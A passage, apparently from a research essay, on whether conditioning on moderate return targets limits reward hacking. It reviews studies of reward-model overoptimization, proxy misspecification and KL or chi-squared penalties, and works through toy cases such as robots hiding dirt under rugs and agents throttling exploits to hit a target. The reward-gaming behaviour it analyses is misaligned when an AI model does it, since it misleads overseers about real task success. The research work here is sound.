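Marks suggests testing these arguments in small grid environments that contain a known exploit. In one, an agent has to water tomatoes but can put a bucket over its head that makes all the tomatoes look watered. The agent would start from demonstrations in which nobody uses the bucket. Researchers would then train it on its own episodes and record how long the exploit takes to appear and whether it appears abruptly or gradually. In an abrupt change, the agent would soon wear the bucket for whole episodes, while in a gradual one it would wear the bucket for parts of some episodes and take many episodes to do so commonly.

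Marks thinks the gradual case is better because people would have more time to intervene. With a fixed moderate target, though, it could be worse. An agent that wears the bucket all the time gets very high scores, which the target excludes. But if the agent wears it for only half an episode, it may get a middling score, and that episode may become an example of how to reach the target.

Another proposal is to use a fixed learned reward to train a model to summarize text. In earlier work, standard reinforcement learning produced summaries that scored well but that people did not like. Marks wants to know whether an agent with a percentile target would take longer to start producing such summaries. Another test would use the Atari game Q*bert, which has an exploit worth unlimited points. Another commenter proposes adding artificial exploits to the game NetHack and checking how often an agent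 first trained on human play finds them.

The results from Zheng and colleagues do not settle these questions, because they measured only the benchmark's own reward. They do suggest that percentile targets lower that reward. In their Hopper runs, a fixed target of twice the expert's return beat every percentile they tried, and higher percentiles did better than lower ones. Part of the gap may come from the amount of data, since low-scoring Hopper episodes end early, so runs with lower percentiles collected fewer steps.

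To test for throttled exploits, an experiment would also need an exploit whose score the agent can adjust, and honest attempts that sometimes miss the target. If honest attempts never missed, gaming at a fixed target would not grow under the model above.

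## Experiments on true reward as a proxy is pushed up

A direct test of moderate targets would train a return-conditioned policy on a proxy with a known flaw, request a range of returns and measure the true return at each one. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton suggested such an experiment with decision transformers in a footnote to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, but they did not run it, and it is unclear whether anyone has since. Researchers have mostly optimized a policy for a flawed proxy and tracked its true reward along the way. Those results are indirect evidence about moderate targets, because an optimizer can reach a middling score differently from the logged episodes with that score, which a return-conditioned policy learns to imitate.

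### A reward model in place of human judges

Measuring true reward thousands of times with human raters would be expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. Its score, which they call the gold reward, served as the true return V. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. The smaller models' scores served as the proxy return U.

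They then optimized a language model for each proxy in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, here with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that updates the model in small steps.

With both methods, the gold reward rose at first and later fell. Gao and colleagues plotted it against d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original model. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. These formulas fit the gain in gold reward:

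best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

In the best-of-n formula, true (gold) reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. Proxy scores grew roughly in proportion to d, so the formula also gives a rough estimate of the gold gain at intermediate proxy scores. A policy with half the proxy gain of the policy at the peak has about three quarters of its gold gain, and one with twice the proxy gain has none. For reinforcement learning, the gain is gone at about 2.7 times the peak distance. True reward was therefore still rising at proxy scores well below the peak, and an operator who stopped there would have given up some of it.

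Better proxies allowed more optimization. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training data generally gave higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less, and models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to extremal Goodhart. In their example, longer answers are always better within the proxy's training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length even when longer answers are no longer better.

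The averages are much smoother than the results for any one prompt. The paper includes a sample of best-of-n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| n | Answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused remark about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
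| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The correct answer has a fairly low proxy score, so a low target would have worked well here. But the tornado and the bore hole have almost the same proxy score, so a target of 0.90 could produce either, even though their gold scores differ by 0.61. The gold model also scores the pothole above the sponge, so it too is only a proxy for human judgment.

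### Stopping at a score and conditioning on it

Best-of-n sampling is closely related to conditioning on a return. Suppose the winning answer has a proxy score of 0.9. The model generated the answers independently and the winner was selected only by its score, so it is a random draw from the original model's answers with a score of 0.9. An ideal return-conditioned policy with a target of 0.9 would draw from the same answers, so both methods have an expected true return of m(0.9).

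The average true return of best-of-n is thus an average of m(u) over the winning scores. Raising n shifts those scores upwards, so the average could fall only if m(u) fell somewhere. Gao and colleagues measured such a decline with best-of-n, so m(u) must turn down at some scores for at least some prompts. This is probably the closest existing evidence to the direct test, but it does not locate the turning point for any particular prompt, because it averages over many prompts and a range of winning scores.

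The same reasoning applies to any method that reweights answers by their proxy score alone. This includes exponential tilting, the weighting by exp(return) that Marks discussed, which is also the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL divergence penalty.

In practice, PPO can also make some answers more common than others with the same score, and it can find answers that the original model would almost never write. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, reinforcement learning at first had a lower gold reward than best-of-n but later reached a higher peak. Some of the difference may arise because two policies with the same average score can have very different score distributions.

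A return target applies to every episode, while an optimizer that stops at a given average may mix ordinary episodes with extreme ones. The office example shows how large the difference could be. In the office with unlimited rugs, a target of 60 selected gaming shifts only 0.7% of the time and gave a true return of about 60. Suppose instead that an optimizer starts with honest shifts that average 50 and learns to cover the whole floor with rugs on one shift in five. Its average proxy reading is then also 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 100 = 60, but its gaming share is 20% and its true return is 40.

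Conditioning on a target return can also do worse than optimization. In the office where each robot carried about 60 rugs, a target of 60 selected gaming shifts 23% of the time and gave a true return of about 46. An optimizer that reached an average of 60 by learning to vacuum faster would have a true return of 60. So whether true reward rises or falls during training does not show whether a moderate target would be safe.

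### How much preference data the proxy had

Aouad and colleagues repeated the language-model experiment in 2026 with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They collected 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them to make up to 300,000 comparisons. They tested the proxies on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers per prompt, using best-of-N and exponential tilting.

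The highest gold reward grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. With error-free comparisons, this curve explained between 97% and 99% of the variation. M and √M fit much worse, but log M was hard to rule out. For the smallest proxy, the statistical test could not distinguish log M from √(log M), and log M fit slightly better when the comparisons contained errors. Under either curve, the highest gold reward rose slowly with more data. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4.

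Each of their data points is the highest average gold reward for any N up to 8,192. Any gain means the best N is greater than 1, so gold reward rose at first here too. But the maximum could be at N = 8,192, so the growth law alone doesn't show that gold reward had begun to fall.

Their theoretical model also includes a case in which gold reward never falls as proxy reward rises. The proxy in that model is the expected gold reward of an answer given the comparisons. For any policy that knows only the prompt and the comparisons, average gold reward then equals average proxy reward, so m(u) = u and lowering the target has no benefit. The amount of data limits how high a proxy score any answer can get, but high scores don't overestimate gold reward on average. A decline in practice therefore means that the trained proxy overestimated the gold reward of its highest-scoring answers.

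Much of the original question could be answered from these data without any new training. Both models scored about a million test answers, so sorting each prompt's answers by proxy score and averaging the gold scores would give m(u) for an ideal return-conditioned policy. This would not show whether a trained policy could hit its targets.

Similar declines occur when there is no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a language model directly on human preferences. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to human ones. The formula for reinforcement learning fit these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes this pattern as recurring in practice,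 with training reward still climbing after other evaluations have peaked. It mentions verbose, confident answers that score well without being more helpful.

### Sudden drops in simulated tasks

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested hand-written proxies instead of learned ones. They wrote nine flawed reward functions for simulations of road traffic, a COVID epidemic and blood glucose control, and for the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and measured the true reward, usually varying the size of the agent's network by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

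| Environment | Proxies tested | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Glucose | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic task, the agent controls some of the cars merging onto a highway. The true reward depends on commute times, but the proxy uses average speed instead. Small networks learned to merge while slightly slowing the other cars. Larger networks learned to stop on the ramp and never merge, which let the many cars already on the highway drive faster but left the people on the ramp stuck. Pan and colleagues call this kind of change a phase transition because the behavior changes at a particular network size and true reward drops sharply.

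In the tasks where true reward fell, a larger network generally meant a higher proxy reward and a lower true one. The comparison is between finished agents, however, so it does not show what happened at middling scores while a single agent was learning. Pan and colleagues did track this in Riverraid, with a proxy that gives too little weight to smooth movement. True reward at first rose along with the proxy and then fell as training continued. (Their summary still lists this proxy as harmless, perhaps because it classifies proxies by the effect of network size.)

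A phase transition could make a moderate target effective. If a log contained episodes from both small and large traffic networks, a target equal to the average speed achieved by the small ones would mostly select episodes in which cars merged, though it would not exclude those in which a car blocked the ramp only part of the time. But an operator who gradually raised the target would get little warning of the sudden change, because true reward may look fine until the target reaches the large networks' scores.

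Other experiments by Pan and colleagues are less encouraging for moderate targets. When they let a traffic agent control its acceleration more precisely, the true reward fell while the proxy reward stayed roughly constant. In the COVID task, more testing of the population gave the agent better information, but its true reward was slightly lower and its proxy reward was similar. Holding the proxy score fixed would not have prevented either drop.

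They also checked whether these failures came from proxies that had little to do with the goal. For each task, they took one saved copy of the agent from the first 1% of training and another from the point where proxy reward was highest. They ran each copy 30 times and calculated the correlation between proxy and true reward across the runs. The correlation was usually lower for the trained agent but still high. Only the task that replaced commute times with average speed had a negative correlation. However, pairs of rewards with very high correlations showed no hacking.

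True reward can fall sharply between two checkpoints even if it is highly correlated with the proxy at both. Suppose an early agent has proxy returns between 30 and 50 and its true return equals its proxy return, while the trained agent has proxy returns between 80 and 90 and its true return is 70 points lower, between 10 and 20. Proxy and true return are perfectly correlated for each agent. In a log with episodes from both, a target of 50 gives a true return of 50 and a target of 90 gives 20. An operator who checked only the correlation within each agent's episodes would see no reason to prefer the lower target.

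### Penalties for leaving ordinary behavior

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving. A proxy counts as reasonable if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. This requirement excludes reward functions that were unrelated to the goal from the start. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for a reasonable proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy.

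This threshold is lower than the one that matters for choosing a target. A policy that has passed its peak and lost half its gain in true reward is still better than the base policy, so it is not hacking by this definition, even though a lower target could improve it.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a policy cannot lose much true reward if it stays close enough to the base policy. Their theorem covers rewards for individual steps, but treating a whole episode as one step gives a version for returns:

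(E_π[V] − E_D[V])/σ_V ≥ (1/r) · [(E_π[U] − E_D[U])/σ_U − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Here D is the base distribution, π is the new policy's distribution of episodes, and σ_U and σ_V are the standard deviations of proxy and true return under D. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures how far π has moved from D. It equals the average, over episodes drawn from π, of each episode's probability under π divided by its probability under D, minus 1.

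This formula also gives a guarantee for return targets. As before, targeting a band that contains a share p of the logged episodes makes those episodes 1/p times as likely, so χ² = 1/p − 1. The table shows the resulting gains, in standard deviations, for the office where readings follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, assuming a correlation of 0.9 between U and V.

| Shifts selected | Share of log | Gain in proxy return | Guaranteed gain in true return |
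|---|---|---|---|
| 45 to 55 | 38% | 0 | −0.6 |
| 65 to 75 | 6.1% | 1.85 | 0.15 |
| Above 65.5 | 6.1% | 1.98 | 0.29 |
| 75 to 85 | 0.6% | 2.79 | −3.1 |

As with the quantilizer's limit on cost, the guarantee depends on how common the selected shifts are, and a top fraction does better than an equally common band. If the correlation is below about 0.88, the band from 65 to 75 has no guaranteed improvement over imitating the whole log.

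Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on the proxy minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy. They used the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators, a language model, and a tomato-watering grid world like the one Marks proposed, but with a sprinkler instead of the bucket. In the glucose task, health is the true reward and the proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin, which reverses the roles Pan and colleagues gave to health and money.

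The experiments compared penalties based on KL divergence with penalties based on χ². The two differ most for behavior that the base policy almost never shows. If a policy makes an action 1,000 times as common as under the base policy, the action's contribution to the KL divergence is proportional to log 1,000, or about 7, while its contribution to χ² is proportional to about 1,000. Either penalty can apply to the actions chosen in each state or to the state-action pairs that the policy visits. These two versions are equivalent for the language model.

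The table shows the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty strength for each method. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL, actions | χ², actions | KL, states and actions | χ², states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
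| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – | – |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In all five environments, true reward rose above the base policy's with some limited optimization of the proxy, then fell below it with full optimization. The gain from limited optimization varied widely. The best penalty in the table recovered about 85% of the difference between the base policy and training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task.

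In every environment except the tomato grid, full optimization lost between 13 and 49 times as much true reward as the best penalty gained. So an operator who is unsure where true reward peaks would have good reason to stop early in such tasks. Laidlaw and colleagues could compare penalty strengths by their true reward, which an operator normally cannot do.

The evidence that χ² works better than KL is less uniform. χ² did better in all four environments when the penalty applied to states and actions together. When the penalty applied only to actions, KL did slightly better in three of five environments. When it applied only to the states visited, KL also did better in the pandemic task (−10.24 versus −10.68) and the traffic task (−1.34 versus −2.18), although the KL results for traffic varied enormously between runs.

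The choice between states and actions mattered more in the glucose task. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose can gradually drift far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, no penalty in a broad class based only on action frequencies can guarantee that true reward won't fall. A return-conditioned policy also works by changing action frequencies, so a small change at each step is not evidence that its episodes remain ordinary.

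For a language model that gives one answer to each prompt, the ideal penalized policy can be compared directly with conditioning. With a KL penalty, that policy is an exponential tilting of the original model. With a χ² penalty, the multiplier on an answer's frequency is linear in its score, with a floor of zero, so a few answers with extreme scores have much less influence. Both policies keep the original model's distribution of answers at each score, so their average true return is a weighted average of m(u). The improvement from 16.37 to 16.94 therefore suggests that m(u) rises over ordinary scores for at least some prompts. The link is weaker for the simulators, where the penalty applies to individual steps and the trained policy can combine them into new episodes.

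The language-model results have the same weakness as those of Gao and colleagues, because the true reward came from another reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy could hack that model too, so they did not train on it to set an upper limit.

### A task where true reward never rose

The cleaning gridworld is an exception to the pattern in which true reward rises and then falls. When Osei trained a network on the sensor's reward for 500 episodes, the true reward stayed near zero throughout. Stopping the training at any middling score would not have produced a robot that reliably delivered dirt.

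The likely reason is that hiding dirt was the easiest way to earn the first point as well as the last. Covering a patch with a rug takes one action, so a robot that acts at random will soon discover it, whereas a delivery takes a long sequence of moves.

A return target would face the same problem if the log came from robots exploring at random. Most episodes that scored 2 out of 4 would probably have done so with rugs or with a load that never reached the bin, and a policy given a target of 2 would copy them. A log from the hand-written honest policy would contain no rugs at any score, so in this task the source of the data matters far more than the choice of target.

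Osei trained a second network with a penalty of 2 points for each rug and for any load still undelivered at the end. It finished with a sensor reading of 23, the same as the first network's, but it used no rugs and delivered two loads. The two policies therefore had the same proxy score but true returns of 0 and 2. Osei states that the second policy never abandoned dirt after picking it up, but its reported cost of 1 with no rugs means it was still carrying a load when the episode ended.

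This result depended on both the penalty and 20 recorded episodes of honest cleaning, which Osei stored separately and used for half of each training batch. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote those episodes, and the robot's true reward fell back towards that of the network without a penalty.

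## Choosing a target without seeing the true reward

Unlike the researchers who ran those experiments, operators usually cannot measure true return. To choose a moderate target, they have to estimate the target beyond which expected true return stops rising. That point depends on how common and how large the proxy's worst errors are.

### How far the turning point moves

In the earlier model with ordinary and large errors, 1% of trajectories had errors with a standard deviation of 10. Now let the share be e and the standard deviation L. Trajectories with large errors become the majority at the score u where the odds equal 1, which gives

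u² = 2 · ln[((1 − e)/e) · √((1 + L²)/1.25)] / (0.8 − 1/(1 + L²))

With L = 10, this score is about 3.3 when e is 10%, 4.1 when it is 1%, and 4.8 when it is 0.1%. Expected true return peaks at a somewhat lower score. In each cell of the table, the first number is the best target and the second is the score at which large errors begin to dominate.

| Share with large errors | L = 3 | L = 10 | L = 30 |
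|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5, 3.0 | 2.7, 3.3 | 3.0, 3.7 |
| 1% | 3.3, 4.0 | 3.4, 4.1 | 3.7, 4.4 |
| 0.1% | 4.1, 4.8 | 4.1, 4.8 | 4.3, 5.1 |

The best target rises by 0.6 to 0.8 when large errors are ten times rarer, but by only 0.3 to 0.5 when they are ten times larger. Larger errors allow a higher target because they spread over a wider range of scores, so fewer of them fall near 3 or 4.

These shifts are small, but the curve falls steeply beyond its peak. The next table shows the expected true return for an operator who picks one of the three best targets for L = 10 without knowing which share is correct.

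| Target | 10% have large errors | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 1.78 | 2.12 | 2.16 |
| 3.4 | 1.26 | 2.46 | 2.69 |
| 4.1 | 0.35 | 1.78 | 3.03 |

An operator who wrongly assumes that large errors are very rare can lose about 1.4, while one who wrongly assumes that they are common can lose about 0.9. So in this model, it is better to set the target too low than too high.

The operator cannot estimate e and L from the log alone, because it contains only U, the sum of V and c. A few scores of 10 or 20 would stand out, since ordinary scores have a standard deviation of only about 1.1, but the log would not show whether they came from high true return or from sensor error. If true return and error swapped distributions, so that a few trajectories were extraordinarily good and the sensor's errors followed the standard bell curve, the log would look the same. A target of 5 would then have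 an expected true return of 4.78 instead of 0.22, and the best target would be the highest score available. No analysis of proxy scores alone can distinguish these cases, so every method of setting a target needs other information or an assumption in its place.

### A percentile of the log

The simplest method is to set the target at a fixed percentile of the logged returns, such as the 95th. The operator needs only the log, but choosing a percentile amounts to assuming how common errors are.

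With L = 10, when 10% of trajectories have large errors, the 95th percentile is a score of about 2.6, and targeting it gives an expected true return of 1.76, almost the best possible. When the share is 1%, the 95th percentile is about 1.9 and targeting it gives 1.50, compared with 2.46 for the best target. When the share is 0.1%, the rule gives 1.47, less than half of the best possible return. The rule never does badly in these three cases, but it gives up much of the achievable return when large errors are rare.

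The best percentiles would be about 95.3, 99.5 and 99.95. In each case, the share of the log above the target is about half the share with large errors, because half of those errors are upward and most of the upward ones exceed the best target. An operator who knows roughly how often the sensor fails badly could therefore set a percentile without knowing what the failures look like. The rule fails if gaming trajectories have middling scores, as in the office where each robot carried about 60 rugs.

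### A bound on the proxy's average error

An operator who knows how accurate the proxy is on ordinary episodes can calculate how hard to select. Suppose that the proxy overrates logged shifts by at most k on average, counting underrated shifts as zero. If a quantilizer keeps the fraction q of shifts that scored at least t, the limit of k/q on its expected cost guarantees an average true return of at least

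t + (E[max(U − t, 0)] − k)/q

The expectation is the average amount by which logged scores exceed t, where scores below t count as zero excess. Raising t improves the guarantee while this average is greater than k and worsens it afterwards. The best cutoff t is therefore the score at which the average excess equals k, and the guaranteed true return is then t.

In the office where readings have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, k = 0.6 gives a cutoff of 61.7, so the operator should keep the top 12%. One way to find k is to check randomly chosen shifts by hand and apply Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. The table assumes that the checked shifts are overrated by 0.6 patches on average, that no error exceeds 100 patches, and that the operator wants 95% confidence.

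| Shifts checked | Upper limit on k | Share to keep | Guaranteed true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.6 | 12% | 61.7 |
| 2,000 | 3.3 | 45% | 51.4 |
| 200 | 9.3 | 79% | 41.9 |

With only 200 checks, the guarantee is barely better than the 40.7 from imitating the whole log, because a random sample may miss rare errors large enough to matter. Learning theory also offers bounds that need no separate checks, but they can be very loose. For example, one bound puts a digit classifier's error rate at no more than about 16%, when the actual rate is around 1.8%.

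A more detailed version replaces the average error with a model of the operator's uncertainty. For each trajectory τ, the model gives a probability density φ(v | τ) over possible true returns v. A generalization bound is a limit on how badly a trained model does on average over new cases from the same distribution. Here it takes the form

E_D[−log φ(V | τ)] ≤ B

where D is the base distribution. The quantity inside the brackets is large when the model gave little probability to the true return. Let C be the largest value that log φ can take, so that −log φ + C is never negative. The argument behind the k/q limit then gives, for a quantilizer Q,

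E_Q[−log φ(V | τ)] + C ≤ (B + C)/q

A smaller q therefore allows larger model errors on the selected trajectories. The operator considers every true reward function that this inequality permits and picks the distribution with the best worst-case true return. The operator selects more strongly as the bound on the model's error tightens.

A model of uncertainty, unlike the average error alone, can favor excluding the highest scores when their true returns are too uncertain. This would justify targeting a middle band, but the operator needs a model that assigns high uncertainty to unusual trajectories. Learning to be less certain about trajectories unlike the data may be easier than learning human values, but the model could still miss a common exploit that looks ordinary.

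### A small number of true-reward measurements

Checks are more useful when they focus on the score the operator intends to request. Suppose someone checks 200 shifts that scored about 60 and establishes from video that all of them were honest. With 95% confidence, the share of gaming shifts at that score is below 1.5%. Even if a gaming shift is worth nothing, the average loss from gaming is then at most 0.9 patches per shift. With only 20 checks, the limits are about 14% and 8 patches.

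An operator can repeat this at several scores and choose the one with the highest average true return. This estimates m(u) directly, without assuming where the errors are. But the highest of several noisy averages is likely to be an overestimate, so the operator should confirm the choice with a fresh set of checks.

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar idea to training. It defines a *proxy point* as the value of a proxy reward beyond which further increases reduce true performance. In its example, GPT-2, an early language model, wrote the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward measured how closely the line's wording matched a reference reply, and another measured whether the two had the same intent, such as asking a question. An average of other automatic measures of quality and variety stood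 in for human ratings.

Training models on one reward at a time made the evaluation score rise and then fall for both rewards. A surface fitted to the evaluation scores as a function of both rewards peaked at a different point from the two proxy points, where the score had peaked for each reward separately. A safe value for one reward can therefore depend on the value of the other, so an operator who calibrates each target separately may set both wrongly.

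Moskovitz and colleagues then trained models to reach the proxy points and stay there. Each reward has a weight that rises while the model's average reward is too low. In the versions that aim for an exact value, the weight falls when the average is too high. One version also keeps the model as close as possible to its original behavior. Finding the points in advance takes several training runs, so they also developed a method that adjusts the targets during a single run, based on periodic measurements of the evaluation score. They report that the constraints improved evaluation performance. Because the constraints apply to average reward, a model could still meet them with a mixture of ordinary and extreme replies.

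*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses this method as a comparison, with a single learned reward model and a gold model as the standard. It repeats the search for the proxy point several times and keeps the most conservative result. This is sensible if overshooting does more harm than undershooting, as in the two-error model.

### Calibrating selection after training

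The same measurements can also be used to limit selection in a model that is already trained. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies best-of-n sampling and two variants. Soft best-of-n chooses randomly among the n answers, favoring high scores to an adjustable degree, and best-of-Poisson draws the number of answers at random. The paper defines the hacking threshold as the setting beyond which true reward falls while proxy reward keeps rising.

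Their algorithm, HedgeTune, needs a set of answers with both proxy and true scores, which might come from human raters or from a judge too expensive to use every time. It converts each proxy score to a percentile x between 0 and 1. If r(x) is the average true reward at that percentile, the best n satisfies

∫ r(x) · (1 + n ln x) · xⁿ⁻¹ dx = 0

with the integral running from 0 to 1. At this n, a slight increase in selection neither raises nor lowers expected true reward. The operator does this calibration once and then uses the resulting n. With the same pairs of scores, the operator of a return-conditioned policy could skip the equation and aim directly at the peak of r(x).

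Expected true reward can have several peaks as selection increases, so the first peak an operator finds may not be the highest. Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that it has at most one turning point, which would make the best setting easy to find, but they state it too broadly, for any bounded true reward. Suppose that answers between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles of proxy score have a true reward of 1, those from there to the 99.999th have 0, those above have 1, and all other answers have 0. Best-of-50 then has an expected true reward of 0.95, best-of-5,000 has 0.06, and best-of-1,000,000 has almost exactly 1. For best-of-n, the theorem does hold if r(x) itself rises and falls only once. Several kinds of error, each common at different scores, can produce several peaks.

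In a test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, Khalaf and colleagues made the true reward equal to the proxy except among the highest scores, where the true reward fell as the proxy rose. When the two differed only for the top 5% of answers, well-tuned soft best-of-n had about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

They also repeated the gold-model experiment with small proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. They scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Calibration found the peak when true reward rose and then fell with stronger selection, but the best setting was no selection when selecting on the proxy lowered true reward throughout. As in the earlier gold-model experiments, the best setting for a single prompt may differ.

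### When the policy misses its target

These methods help a return-conditioned policy only if it earns roughly the return the operator requests. Early results from Chen and colleagues were encouraging, but later tests found large gaps between requested and earned returns.

Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, tested seven evenly spaced targets between roughly the lowest and highest 5% of returns in each dataset. They rescaled returns so that the lowest target is 0 and the highest is 100. Their model, RADT, processes the requested returns separately from states and actions so that the network cannot easily ignore the request. The table shows their results averaged over four simulated robots.

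| Data | Average miss, decision transformer | Average miss, RADT |
|---|---|---|
| Everything an agent did while learning to a medium level | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Medium-level and expert policies | 17.3 | 8.9 |
| A medium-level policy only | 28.5 | 20.0 |

Tanaka and colleagues attribute the poor results on some of the medium-level data to a very uneven distribution of returns. This is again the problem of a target that is moderate but rare in the data. (Their appendix puts RADT's average reduction in error at 44.6% on the robots and 65.5% on Atari games, which is close to what their tables give. The introduction's figures of 54.9% and 34.4% do not fit the tables.)

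On the Atari game Q*bert, the decision transformer missed the target return by an average of 184, nearly twice the range of targets, although results varied greatly between training runs. On one dataset for a four-legged robot, it exceeded every target by a wide margin. Tanaka and colleagues found that the network gave most of its attention to the robot's state and very little to the requested return, so it behaved much the same whatever the target.

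In the office, the 5th and 95th percentiles are about 33 patches apart. On the robots, the decision transformer's overall average miss was 19.5 on Tanaka and colleagues' scale, which would be about six patches in the office. RADT's average of 10.8 would be between three and four. If only readings from 55 to 65 are safe, a typical miss by the decision transformer would take a policy with a target of 60 outside the safe range.

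*Double Check My Desired Return* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Doctor, a system that proposes actions for several returns near the target, estimates the future reward from each, and picks the action whose estimate is closest to the target. In a maze where the agent earns more by staying close to a goal, targets of 10, 40 and 80 produced returns of 37.80, 46.85 and 80.16. The return almost matched the highest target but exceeded the lowest by nearly 28. The agent earns some reward everywhere in this maze, so a return as low as 10 may have been hard to get.

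On medium-level data for three simulated robots, Doctor missed its target by 10 to 16 on average, compared with 13 to 29 without the check. Pei and colleagues also tested it on simulated medical treatment, with targets of 0.4 and 0.8 times the highest return in the data. Compared with plain imitation, the lower target raised clinical return by 22% and cut adverse events by 52%, while the higher target raised clinical return by 65% and cut adverse events by 40%. Moving from the higher target to the lower one reduced adverse events by about 20% and clinical return by about 26%. Changing the target barely affected the decision transformer.

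*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* presents Q-Align DT, which trains a second network to estimate future reward and penalizes the policy when a higher target leads to an action with a lower estimate. The tests covered targets across the benchmark's full range. On a scale where 100 is an expert's score, the root-mean-square error averaged 9.0 for Q-Align DT, 18.6 for RADT and 21.4 for the decision transformer, though Q-Align DT's error ranged from 1.2 to 17.8 across datasets. These figures are not comparable with those from Tanaka and colleagues, who measured misses differently and avoided extreme targets.

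Two other methods in that comparison, which push the policy towards actions with high estimated reward, had average errors of 32.8 and 34.2. They tended to earn high returns regardless of the target, which is the most dangerous kind of error for an operator who lowered the target to avoid exploits. A decision transformer that does not respond to its target may be less dangerous, because it tends to earn the returns most common in its data and so would come close to imitating the logged behavior.

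More accurate control can also weaken the case for a moderate target. Doctor can combine parts of different episodes to reach returns that no logged episode earned. Its episodes that score 60 may not resemble the logged ones, so m(60) and the k/p limit may not apply to them. Its check may also favor throttled exploits if they hit the target more reliably than honest work does.

The two-error model shows how much missing the target lowers the expected true return when the safe range is narrow. Assume again that L = 10 and 1% of trajectories have large errors, and that the policy's episodes have the same mix of errors as logged episodes with the same achieved score. If the policy scores one point above its target half the time and one point below it the other half, a target of 3.4 gives an expected true return of 1.49, compared with 2.46 if the policy always hits the target. The best target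 is then about 2.7, which gives 1.86. An operator who expects misses should therefore aim well below the estimated peak.

The operator can at least see when the policy misses its target, because the proxy U is visible even when the true reward V is not. A trial run at each target shows what the policy earns, and the operator can adjust the target to compensate. If the policy earns 75 when the target is 60, a target of 45 might produce 60, unless the policy ignores its target. But two policies can earn 60 in different ways, so the operator should check the true return of some episodes from the trained policy as well as those in the log.
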